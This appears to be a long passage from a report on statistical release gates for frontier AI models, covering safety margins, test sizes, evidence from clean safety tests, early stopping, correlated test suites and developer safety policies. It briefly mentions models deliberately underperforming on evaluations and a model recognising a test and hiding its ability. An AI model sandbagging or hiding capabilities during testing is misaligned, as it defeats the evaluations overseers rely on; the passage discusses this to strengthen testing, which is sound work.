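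Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest a general version of this, multicalibration, which corrects the estimates within many groups of cases and takes fewer resources than retraining. But estimating either part of the regret requires many cases with known outcomes. A developer that releases a few models a year would have to rely on stronger elicitation on a sample of tasks instead.

### A cut-off that needs no forecast

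The probability p depends on what the developer expected before the test, and an even spread means it had no strong expectation. If the developer instead forecast the model's capability as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best cut-off would be 42 for a forecast centred on 30 and 32 for one centred on 70. A developer that expects its model to be harmless would therefore use a smaller safety margin, and a regulator might not accept that forecast.

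Minimax regret avoids this dispute. Dominitz and Manski use maximum regret both to judge a rule and to choose its cut-off, picking the one that minimizes the largest expected loss. Under fixed cost, the worst cases in the running example lie next to the threshold. The expected loss is $99 million times the chance of release for a model just above 50, and $1 million times the chance of a hold for one just below. Raising the cut-off increases the first loss and decreases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. They are equal when the chance of release is 1 percent, which again gives a cut-off of 38.4. The largest expected loss is then $0.99 million.

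The two rules give the same cut-off when costs are fixed and models are spread evenly. Under proportional cost they differ slightly, with minimax regret giving a cut-off of 41.8 and minimizing average loss giving 41.4. They disagree most when the developer has a strong forecast, because the forecast changes the cut-off that minimizes average loss but not the minimax one. If the forecast is reliable, the minimax rule ignores useful information.

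Uncertainty about the bias causes more trouble for the minimax-regret rule. The error budget put the total bias between −19 and +4 points, with noise of 7.9. To protect against a bias of −19, the rule would need a cut-off of about 12.6 on the raw score. With that cut-off and a bias of −8, the best estimate, the developer would release only about 3 percent of its models. Its largest expected loss would still be 1 million dollars, the same as if it held every model, so under minimax regret it has no reason to run the test.

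Dominitz and Manski show how much the result depends on which states of the world the analyst considers possible. They calculated maximum regret for a population divided into four groups by one characteristic. When they allowed any pattern of risk across the groups, flawed prediction models often had a high maximum regret. When they assumed that risk never falls as the characteristic increases, the same models often came close to zero regret if the cut-off was well chosen. A developer using this rule needs no forecast but must still defend the range of bias it considers possible.

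### Error rates in a simulated gate

*AGO AI Quality Gate*, the product gate for systems that look up documents, calculates the chance that a new version's pass rate is more than 3 points worse than the current version's. It blocks the new version if that chance is above 80 percent, and sends it to a person for review if the chance is above a lower threshold. The paper tests this rule on simulated versions that are 5 points worse than the current one, equally good, or 5 points better, with 1,000 comparisons for each combination of scenario and test size. It compares the rule with a simple gate that releases any version whose observed pass rate is no more than 3 points lower.

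The table shows how often each gate released the new version without review. The AGO figures are for its stricter setting, which calls for review at a 40 percent chance:

| True change in pass rate | Simple gate, 20 cases | AGO, 20 cases | Simple gate, 200 cases | AGO, 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 41.8% | 33.0% | 29.3% | 22.2% |
| None | 59.7% | 51.4% | 82.1% | 76.2% |
| 5 points better | 76.7% | 71.5% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

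With 200 cases, the stricter rule stops about 7 more of every 100 worse versions, but also 6 more of every 100 unchanged ones. Increasing the test from 20 to 200 cases improves both figures at once, which moving the cut-off can't do. More than a fifth of the worse versions still get through, because with 200 cases in each run the measured difference between two versions has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, so a true drop of 5 points often looks smaller than 3.

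The default setting triggers review when there is a 50 percent chance that a version is worse. This offers little protection: it released 29.8 to 43.9 percent of the worse versions, depending on the number of cases, about as many as the simple gate. By the cost rule, even the stricter setting makes sense only if a bad release costs no more than 1.5 times as much as an unnecessary review. The paper contrasts the cost of a consultant's time with the cost of a failure in production, which suggests a much higher ratio and therefore a much lower threshold for review.

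### How developers set thresholds and margins

AI developers mostly define dangerous-capability thresholds in words rather than scores. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of twelve company policies, and named only xAI and Magic as relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds in its policy as more flexible while understanding of these risks is still developing.

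OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats, and Critical if it can, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. One of the few numerical thresholds is for AI research, where a model is Critical if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

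Before testing a model, OpenAI chooses "indicative thresholds", which are levels of performance on automated tests that suggest the model may have reached a capability threshold. These are cut-offs like the one in the running example, but crossing one doesn't establish that the model has reached the capability threshold. An internal advisory group can ask for deeper evaluation, such as laboratory studies or testing by experts, and bases its conclusion on all the evidence. OpenAI's leadership then decides whether to accept the group's recommendation.

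OpenAI allows for error in several ways. It tests versions of the model that rarely refuse, using the best available tools, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model might be deliberately underperforming, OpenAI says it will either find a way to overcome this or use a conservative upper estimate. It also starts work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before formally finding that it has. These practices act as a safety margin, but the framework gives no method for calculating its size, so an outsider can't tell whether the margin would cover a bias of 3 points or 15.

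Google DeepMind has described its safety margin as an early warning. Its framework defines critical capability levels at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In version 1.0, the company planned to test its models often enough to get notice before they reached such a level (Google DeepMind, 2024). If a model triggered the warning before the mitigations were ready, the company would pause further development or deployment, or run more precise tests. Version 2.0 added an "alert threshold" to the early warning tests, a cut-off placed so that the warning comes before the critical level.

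Google DeepMind (2025) also applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, added a further category, "tracked capability levels", in some risk areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the new levels but objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with little external accountability.

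Anthropic changed its approach more fundamentally in February 2026. Under version 2.2 of its policy, as quoted by METR, a "Capability Threshold" determined when Anthropic had to strengthen its protections, and "Required Safeguards" specified what those protections had to achieve. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that Anthropic had found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected.

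The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, is organized around a roadmap of safety goals and a series of risk reports, with provisions for external review. In an April update, Anthropic authorized the trust that helps oversee the company to request such reviews. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* considers it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. But a critic, thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees flexibility as the new policy's basic principle and says the change broke promises people had relied on. Anyone judging a release gate can check a fixed threshold with required safeguards more easily than a report that weighs risks case by case, but only if the threshold is clear enough to apply.

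### Precautionary classifications

When tests leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer can treat the model as though it has. In the July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, OpenAI classified the agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI took the same approach in cybersecurity in the February 2026 system card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

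OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general goal. OpenAI based its conclusion on internal tests from the previous few days and on expert views. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

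OpenAI responded by restricting the model's access to networks and tools, monitoring its reasoning for signs of risky actions, and pausing internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the stricter controls. By 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI rated the model Critical on 1 September. OpenAI began a limited release two days later.

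OpenAI therefore took the August precaution 25 days before the rating that justified it. That counts in favour of acting early, but one case can't show whether OpenAI's margin is the right size, especially since OpenAI made both judgments.

"Cannot rule out" also does not specify p, which could be 1 percent or 40 percent. Acting at a low probability is easier to justify when the response is extra security rather than a hold. If unnecessary controls cost 0.1 million dollars in the running example and missing a dangerous model still cost 99 million, the developer should apply the controls when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.1 percent, which corresponds to a score of 34.6.

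A precautionary finding may have different consequences from a confirmed one. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required the company to halt further development of a model that reached Critical in cybersecurity until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In August 2026, while the rating was still undecided, OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet its new controls.

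### Delayed models and unknown costs

A large margin delays many useful models. In the running example, the developer holds almost half of the safe ones, which minimizes the average loss only because a false hold is assumed to cost just 1 million dollars. If a false hold cost 10 million, the best cut-off would be 43.4, with an average loss of 1.8 million dollars. Keeping the cut-off at 38.4 would result in an average loss of 2.4 million. Developers that leave lost benefits to users out of their calculations will therefore set the margin too wide.

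A more precise test would let the developer reduce the delays without accepting more risk. With a σ of 2.5, the best margin leads to false holds for 12 percent of all models instead of 23 percent. The developer would need to calculate separately whether that is worth the cost of further testing. The developer can also offer restricted access to models whose scores fall within the margin, if the restrictions remove enough of the danger.

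A more basic objection is that nobody knows the costs. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call estimates of the risk from AI highly unreliable. Other industries set explicit limits on risk. In American aviation, for instance, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. AI companies can't yet estimate their risks well enough to rely on such limits. Koessler and colleagues also worry that a limit on estimated risk would tempt companies to produce low estimates. They recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds.

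The margin is not very sensitive to the costs. If a false release costs 9 times as much as a false hold, the margin is 1.28σ. At 99 times it is 2.33σ, and at 999 times it is 3.09σ. Suppose the true ratio in the example is 99, for which the minimum loss is 0.27 million dollars per model. A developer that mistakenly used 999 would set the cut-off at 34.5 and lose 0.31 million. One that used 9 would set it at 43.6 and lose 0.60 million. One that left the cut-off at 50, which amounts to assuming that the two mistakes cost the same, would lose 4.0 million.

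Published definitions of severe harm can also help estimate the cost of a false release. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a false release raised the chance of a 200-billion-dollar disaster by 0.05 percentage points, its expected cost would be 100 million dollars, close to the figure in the example. The probability is the weak point of this estimate. It could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which would change the margin by roughly one standard deviation, based on the figures above.

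Someone also has to decide how to weigh harm to the public against a company's revenue and its users' benefits. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to decide how much risk is acceptable. A regulator could set the cost ratio and leave the developer to measure the noise and bias of its own tests. The developer then couldn't pick a ratio that lets it deploy its latest model.

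## Deciding how much testing is enough

A developer can make a capability estimate more precise by adding tasks to the test, but each task costs money. In the running example, suppose a task costs 1,000 dollars, including the work of writing and grading it. The developer should keep adding tasks as long as the next one lowers the expected loss by more than 1,000 dollars.

### The best number of tasks

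The example's σ of 5 points was for 100 tasks, so with n tasks σ is 50/√n and σ² is 2,500/n. Take the simplest gate again, with equal costs for both mistakes, the cut-off at the threshold and no bias. The earlier formulas then give these average losses per model, in millions of dollars:

Loss under proportional cost = 0.02 × 2,500/(2n) = 25/n

Loss under fixed cost = 0.798 × 0.02 × 50 × 50/√n = 39.9/√n

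Doubling the number of tasks halves the loss under proportional cost but lowers it by only 29 percent under fixed cost. The test itself costs 0.001n million dollars. The total is lowest where one more task saves exactly what it costs:

Proportional cost: 25/n² = 0.001, so n = √25,000 ≈ 158

Fixed cost: 19.95/n^1.5 = 0.001, so n = 19,950^(2/3) ≈ 736

| Tasks | σ (points) | Loss plus test cost, proportional ($ million) | Loss plus test cost, fixed ($ million) |
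|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.35 | 4.09 |
| **158** | **4.0** | **0.32** | 3.33 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 0.46 | 2.39 |
| **736** | **1.8** | 0.77 | **2.21** |
| 1,600 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 2.60 |

The total cost changes slowly near the best number of tasks, so a rough calculation is enough. Misjudging the type of cost that mistakes carry is more expensive. For example, a developer that runs 158 tasks when mistakes have a fixed cost loses 1.1 million dollars more per model than it needs to.

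Higher stakes don't always call for a larger test. When a false release costs 99 million dollars and a false hold costs 1 million, the best safety margin prevents most of the loss, leaving about 2.7/√n million dollars for a test of n tasks. The best test then has only about 121 tasks, and the total cost is 0.36 million dollars per model, compared with 0.5 million for holding every model without a test. If tasks cost more than about 2,600 dollars each, holding every model would be cheaper.

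### More tasks or better elicitation

Extra tasks of the same kind don't reduce bias. Suppose the scores are 8 points too low, as in the error budget, and the developer hasn't noticed. Under fixed cost, the average loss is $8.2 million with 100 tasks and $8.0 million with 736. The 636 extra tasks cost $636,000 but reduce the average loss by only about $230,000. Without the bias, they would reduce it by $2.5 million.

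If the developer keeps the 100 tasks and uses stronger elicitation to recover 6 of the 8 points, the loss falls to 4.3 million dollars. The stronger elicitation therefore saves the developer money if it adds less than 3.9 million dollars per model to the cost of testing.

A developer can subtract a bias it knows about, but its estimate of the bias will be somewhat wrong. If that estimate has a standard deviation of 4 points, the remaining error costs 160,000 dollars per model under proportional cost, about as much as the noise in a 158-task test. An elicitation study that halved this uncertainty would save 120,000 dollars, while spending 120,000 dollars on 120 more tasks would save only 68,000. In general, the developer should spend the next dollar where it lowers the expected loss most, which is often on elicitation after the first few hundred tasks.

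### Tests that find no harmful behaviour

Many safety tests count harmful outputs. When a model produces none, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the result leaves no doubt. Kaur instead asks how much such a result should change the developer's mind.

The method compares two possibilities. Either the model's harm rate is at an elevated level p, or it is at an acceptable level, which Kaur usually sets at half of p. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of seeing it at the elevated rate divided by the chance of seeing it at the acceptable rate:

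Likelihood ratio = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. For a harm rate of 0.1 percent, a clean result on AdvBench has a ratio of 0.77. A developer that initially saw a 50 percent chance that the model has the elevated rate would lower that estimate to about 44 percent.

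The required ratio follows from the same cost rule as the cut-off. Let L be the cost of a false release divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let O be the prior odds that the rate is elevated. After a clean result, the odds are O times the likelihood ratio, and release is the cheaper choice if they are at most 1/L. The ratio must therefore be no higher than

τ = 1/(L × O)

If a false release costs 100 times as much as a delay and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01. The table shows how many clean prompts this standard requires. It also shows the chance of what Kaur calls false certification, in which a model with the elevated rate produces no harmful output:

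| Elevated harm rate | Prompts needed | False certification, 520 prompts | False certification, 2,100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 915 | 0.5% | Almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 | 59.4% | 12.2% |
| 0.01% | 92,097 | 94.9% | 81.1% |
| 0.001% | 921,028 | 99.5% | 97.9% |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is enough to test for a harm rate of 1 percent but far too few for the lower rates. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the practical limit, which is barely enough to test for a rate of 0.01 percent at this standard. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends that developers stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

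These sample sizes are for distinguishing a rate from one half as large. If the acceptable rate were a tenth of the elevated one, 509 prompts would be enough at 1 percent instead of 915. The number needed also depends on the prior odds. A developer with good reason to think the acceptable rate is nine times as likely as the elevated one would need only 478 prompts, so developers have an incentive to claim such odds.

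Even a small test puts an upper limit on the harm rate. If 520 prompts produce no harmful outputs, we can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. Kaur suggests that developers publish this limit instead of just reporting that they found no harmful outputs.

Kaur also argues that for common harms, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1 percent, it carries 1.4 times as much evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is less surprising than it sounds, because both results favour the acceptable rate. A model with the elevated rate should produce about five harmful outputs and one with the acceptable rate between two and three, so even a single failure favours the acceptable rate by a factor of about seven.

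A dangerous-capability gate often depends on whether the model can do something at all. One harmful output that testers can reproduce is strong evidence that it can, but a clean result is almost no evidence that it can't if the model rarely displays the ability.

### Sharper tests instead of larger ones

A clean result is informative only if a dangerous model would probably have failed the test and an acceptable one would probably have passed. Suppose a team of skilled attackers gets harmful output from 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio of dangerous to acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Kaur calculates that a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1 percent. If three independent campaigns fail, the ratio falls to 1/729, well below the standard of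 0.01.

If the same team also succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable models, each failed campaign would have a ratio of only two thirds, and meeting the standard would take 12 campaigns. The attack success rate that developers like to report is 90 percent for dangerous models in both cases, so a developer can't tell from it how much a failed campaign means. Kaur invented these rates to show the principle.

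To estimate the 90 percent figure for a real team, a developer needs a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says developers often build such models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. The other rate is harder to estimate because it requires models known to be acceptable. If the model under test recognises the test and hides its ability, the test's success on the reference model will overstate how well it detects that ability.

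All these calculations assume independent trials. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the answer to the last, has run one campaign rather than a hundred trials. Related prompts on a fixed list cause a milder version of this problem. If the prompts fall into groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the number needed rises from 915 to roughly 3,100. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2 as an example of unclear counting. The report flagged four of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, so readers cannot work out the harm rate per answer, which is what matters to users.

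The harm rates are also assumptions, because developers publish few estimates. Kaur, the paper's only author, works for the research arm of a security company. The mathematics is old and easy to check, so the single authorship matters mainly for the choice of rates and the comparison of test prompts with real use. That comparison found that the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench differ markedly from 9,089 ordinary user queries. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with. A test that leaves out the prompts attackers use can't put an upper limit on the harm rate they will achieve, however many clean answers it produces.

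### Stopping a test early

So far, the developer has chosen the number of tasks in advance. It could save money by checking the results along the way and stopping once the answer is clear, but each extra check adds another chance of a score that is low by luck. In the running example, a model with a true capability of 55 has a 16 percent chance of scoring 50 or less on one 100-task test. If the developer ran the test up to five times, with new tasks each time, and released the model after the first score of 50 or less, the chance of a false release would be 58 percent.

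Medical researchers have long used sequential tests to avoid this problem. The Pocock method, a common version, requires stronger evidence at every check so that the chance of a false alarm across all checks stays at, say, 5 percent. Researchers must set the maximum number of checks in advance. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied the method to the results of 206 models that interpret images and text. They stopped testing a model once it was clearly below 60 points or its score was known to within 2 points. This took 30 percent of the full set of questions, compared with 50 percent when they stopped only once the score was known to within 2 points.

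Another approach measures evidence against a hypothesis by a bettor's winnings. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical methods, describes a bettor who wagers against the hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. In that case, a bettor who starts with 1 dollar has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 dollars, however long the game lasts. The developer can therefore check the results after every task and reject the hypothesis as soon as the bettor holds 20 dollars, with at most a 5 percent chance of rejecting it wrongly.

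Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use this idea to track a model's score. They run one game against each possible score and keep the scores not yet rejected. The remaining range, called a confidence sequence, has a 95 percent chance of containing the true score at every check. An ordinary confidence interval has that guarantee only at a sample size chosen in advance. A developer using a confidence sequence could act as soon as the whole range lay on one side of the cut-off.

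The savings depend on how far the model is from the threshold. For a model d points away, a 95 percent interval excludes the threshold after roughly (98/d)² tasks, and repeated checks raise that number somewhat. A model 20 points away needs about 24 tasks, one 5 points away needs 384, and one 1 point away needs about 9,600, which would cost 9.6 million dollars. That could be worthwhile under fixed cost, where the expected loss for a model 1 point away is 21 million dollars after 100 tasks. Under proportional cost the expected loss is only 0.42 million, so the developer should stop testing much earlier and accept the risk of a mistake. Testing every model until the interval excludes the threshold spends the most on models closest to it, where mistakes cost the least under proportional cost.

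Picking the most informative tasks might also save money, but the evidence is mixed. Hsu and Shekhar used older models' results to choose questions for a new one, and on some of their synthetic datasets, choosing at random worked better. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which methods that estimate a full score from a small subset rarely beat a random sample when the new model was stronger than the earlier ones, as it usually is at a release gate. The paper also cites a newer method that did beat random sampling.

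Early stopping is less useful for showing that a problem is absent. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) considers an auditor who searches for a group of cases on which a model does badly. The auditor can stop early if the search finds one. But the paper proves that no rule allowing repeated checks lets the auditor usefully conclude, before using up the budget, that no such group exists, because the remaining searches might still find one.

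An outsider can't judge a result without knowing how the tester decided when to stop testing. The reporting format proposed in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) therefore includes an explanation of how testers chose the sample size and dealt with optional stopping.

### Release rules for generated programs

In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) tested a betting rule on actual release decisions, though for individual programs instead of whole models. A small language model wrote ten successive programs for each coding task. After each program, the rule either released it or continued, based on the results of 30 tests. Another 70 hidden tests determined whether the program was correct.

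The rule compares each program's score with those of 170 earlier programs that scored well but were wrong. The higher the new score ranks among these failures, the more the bettor wins. If the permitted rate of false releases is 10 percent, the rule releases a program when the winnings reach ten times the starting stake.

| Rule | Released on 30 tasks the model never solved | Released on 148 tasks it solved at least once |
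|---|---|---|
| Release when the model seems confident | 76.7% | 78.4% |
| Release when scores are high and stable | 23.3% | 93.2% |
| Single score, 10% limit | 0% | 0% |
| Betting rule, 10% limit | 0% | 77.0% |

The single-score rule never released anything because 24 of the 170 failures had perfect scores, so even a perfect score was not enough evidence on its own. The betting rule could combine evidence from several good scores, but it had to wait until the sixth program on average.

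The safety result is weaker than it looks, because no false releases on 30 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5 percent, by the same calculation as for clean safety tests. The guarantee also assumes that, whatever has happened so far, a wrong program is no more likely to get a high score than the programs in the comparison pool. This assumption can fail. On one task, the model kept producing wrong programs that passed 29 of the 30 visible tests, and the winnings grew with each one, reaching 5.5 times the stake after ten programs. At that pace, they would have exceeded ten times the stake on the fourteenth program, and the rule would have released a wrong answer.

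A developer would struggle to use this method to decide whether to release a model, because it would need 170 models that looked safe and proved dangerous, and hidden tests that show which models are dangerous. It has neither. A workflow also involves many low-stakes decisions, so an error rate of 10 percent may be acceptable there, whereas wrongly releasing one frontier model could be disastrous. The lesson about repeated checks still applies, because a developer that retests a model after each small change and stops at the first good score has the same problem as the confidence rule in the table.

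### How often to test

Capability keeps rising after a test, as developers train new versions and find better tools for existing ones. Even an accurate test therefore gives an outdated answer after a while. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how long a dangerous capability can go unnoticed. Danger runs from 0 to 10 in their model and rises by one level per time step, and the threshold is 5. Tests may miss an ability but never raise a false alarm, and the estimate is the highest level at which some test has detected danger. If the tests have a constant sensitivity of k per level, the chance that they still haven't revealed the crossing when danger is x levels above the threshold is

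P(not yet detected) = e^(−kx)

Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. Evaluators notice that the threshold has been crossed after an average delay of 0.5 steps with the more sensitive set and 1.5 steps with the less sensitive one, which misses the crossing altogether almost 10 percent of the time. If evaluators have few tests for dangers above level 6, the less sensitive set misses the crossing 40 percent of the time and the more sensitive set about 10 percent. If the threshold lies in the range with few tests, both sets miss the crossing more than 80 percent of the time.

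These simulations vary how well the tests cover each level of danger, but not how often anyone runs them. Bova and colleagues only remark that infrequent sampling can lead to sudden jumps in the error, even past a threshold. It is easy to add the interval between tests to their model. If the developer tests every T steps and the crossing is equally likely at any point in between, a detectable ability waits T/2 steps on average for the next test. Ignoring the upper end of the scale, the average delay is then

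Average delay = 1/k + T/2

With the better set, where k is 2, and a test every four steps, the delay is 2.5 steps, 2 of which are spent waiting for the next test. Running the tests twice as often would shorten the delay by a full step, while making them twice as sensitive would shorten it by a quarter of a step.

In the running example, suppose capability rises by 2 points a month and the developer tests every six months. Even if the test is perfectly accurate, a model that scores 45 will cross the threshold of 50 after two and a half months and reach 57 before the next test. To rule this out, the developer would have to lower the cut-off by 12 points, in addition to any margin for noise. Monthly tests would reduce the extra margin to 2 points.

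The loss from waiting between tests depends on how harm accumulates after a model crosses the capability threshold. If the model does a fixed amount of harm each month, the expected loss from a crossing is proportional to the interval between tests. If the monthly harm is proportional to the model's distance above the threshold, the loss grows with the square of the interval, because a longer wait means both more months of harm and more harm per month. In that case, testing twice as often cuts the loss to a quarter but doubles the cost of testing.

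Bova and colleagues advise evaluators to divide their budget between tests near the current level of capability and tests for more severe dangers. If evaluators run only the first kind, their underestimate of the danger grows over time. If they run only the second, they can't see the trend towards the threshold and may invest too little before AI systems reach it. Bova and colleagues' model is simple, though. It puts all dangers on one scale, and they expect some of its assumptions to fail in practice. After looking at real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, they also concluded that it would be hard to estimate the tests' sensitivity from such results. The rate at which capabilities grow is uncertain too, so a fixed testing schedule may be too slow. A developer could instead run a cheap benchmark frequently and repeat the full test whenever the score has risen by a set amount.

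## Combining several tests and picking among many models

So far, the developer in the running example has used one test on one model. A real release decision often involves several tests, and a training run can produce hundreds of checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model. The developer then has to decide how many tests a model must pass and which passing model to release.

### Requiring r passes out of k tests

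A common rule releases a model only if it passes every test. A pass here means any result that favours release, so at a dangerous-capability gate it is a score below the limit. The rule guards against false releases, but a single wrong result is enough to hold back a good model. A partial-pass rule instead requires r passes out of k tests. In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Marco Pollanen calculates how such rules trade false releases against holding back good models.

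Pollanen divides models into acceptable ones, which the developer should release, and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable model passes any given test with probability p, the miss rate, and an acceptable model fails it with probability η, the false-alarm rate. His main example assumes that p is 30 percent, η is 5 percent, and the pool contains 10 acceptable and 1,000 unacceptable models.

If the tests are independent, an unacceptable model passes all eight with probability 0.3⁸, or about 0.007 percent, and an acceptable one with probability 0.95⁸, or 66 percent. On average, the gate clears 6.6 acceptable models and 0.07 unacceptable ones, so 99 percent of the cleared models are acceptable. With seven tests, 97 percent would be acceptable. Under the cost rule, a 99 percent target suits a developer for whom a false release costs 99 times as much as a false hold.

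With a larger suite, rules that allow some failures do much better than requiring a pass on every test. Requiring 20 passes out of 20 keeps only 36 percent of the acceptable models, while requiring 15 out of 20 keeps nearly all of them and still meets the 99 percent target.

### Tests that go wrong together

Tests are rarely independent, since a flaw that escapes one benchmark will often escape similar ones. Pollanen represents this with a hidden factor θ, which differs between models but affects all of a model's results. The model's underlying score on test j is

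S_j = √ρ × θ + √(1 − ρ) × ε_j

where θ and the separate noise terms ε_j all follow standard bell curves. The model passes if S_j exceeds a level that produces the assumed error rate. The correlation ρ measures how much the underlying scores of models of the same kind vary together across tests. For an unacceptable model, a high θ means that the whole suite is bad at detecting its flaw. Once θ is fixed, the results are independent and the number of passes follows a binomial distribution. Averaging over θ gives the chance of clearing the gate.

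The table shows how many tests a pass-all rule needs to reach the 99 percent target:

| Correlation ρ | Tests needed | Acceptable models kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 9.7% |

An unacceptable model that has passed the first 50 tests probably has a high θ, so it will probably pass the next one too. Each extra test therefore catches few unacceptable models but still gives acceptable models another chance to fail. Pollanen proves that, under his assumptions, a large enough pass-all suite can reach any target short of 100 percent, but the share of acceptable models that pass falls towards zero as the suite grows.

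Correlation also removes most of the advantage of partial-pass rules. With 20 tests and a ρ of 0.1, a model must pass at least 19, and the gate keeps 74 percent of the acceptable models. With a ρ of 0.3, no rule meets the target with 40 tests or fewer, and with 80 tests only pass-all does, keeping 28 percent. Pollanen recommends the most lenient rule that meets the target. If ρ is the same for acceptable and unacceptable models, a stricter rule always raises the share of cleared models that are acceptable, so a developer that looks only at that share will choose pass-all.

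Averaging the scores instead of counting passes doesn't avoid the problem. If several tests each have a σ of 5 and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the σ of their average score stays above 2.7 however many tests there are. A developer may therefore gain more from one test of a different kind than from dozens of similar ones.

### A sweep of 500 checkpoints

Pollanen also works through a release decision with invented numbers. A team has 500 checkpoints and expects 10 of them to be acceptable. It has 12 tests with the same error rates as before, and it assumes a ρ of 0.2 but has never measured it.

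| Rule | True ρ | Acceptable models kept, of 10 | Expected false releases | Cleared models that are acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 94% |
| 11 of 12 | 0.2 | 8.6 | 2.3 | 79% |
| 12 of 12 | 0.4 | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 11 of 12 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 40% |

If the team is right about ρ, requiring the twelfth pass prevents 1.9 false releases and causes 2.4 false holds, so the requirement is worthwhile if a false release costs more than about 1.3 times as much as a false hold. But pass-all still clears one unacceptable model for every 15 acceptable ones, so if a false release costs 99 times as much as a false hold, the team would do better to release nothing.

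If ρ is really 0.4, expected false releases under pass-all rise from 0.4 to 4.3. Misjudging the correlation this way does more harm than lowering the required number of passes from 12 to 11. The error matters even more when the team decides how many tests to build, because reaching the 99 percent target takes 22 tests if ρ is 0.2 and 216 if it is 0.4.

Pollanen calculated all of these figures from assumed error rates and did not measure any real release process. He also assumes that every test has the same error rates and that only one hidden factor links the tests. Public leaderboards can't supply the missing correlation between the tests' mistakes, because they don't show which models are acceptable. In a mixture of strong and weak models, scores on different tests rise and fall together even if the tests' mistakes are unrelated.

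### Certifying a gate

A team with enough labelled data doesn't need the hidden-factor model. It can run the suite on models known to be acceptable or unacceptable and count how many of each kind clear the gate. From these counts it calculates an upper confidence limit on the rate at which unacceptable models clear the gate and a lower limit on the rate for acceptable ones. Combined with the proportion of acceptable models in the pool, these limits give a minimum for the share of cleared models that are acceptable. A team that wants to choose among 20 rules must list them in advance and use stricter limits, so that all 40 limits, two per rule, hold at once with 95 percent confidence.

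Certifying the 99 percent target would take far more models than frontier developers have. For a rule that keeps at least 30 percent of acceptable models, the team would need about 221,000 unacceptable models, none of which cleared the gate, and for a rule that keeps 9.7 percent, about 682,000. Checkpoints from the same training run don't count as independent examples.

The certificate also applies only to a model drawn at random from the pool. If several checkpoints pass the gate, picking one by its score introduces another error.

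### The optimizer's curse

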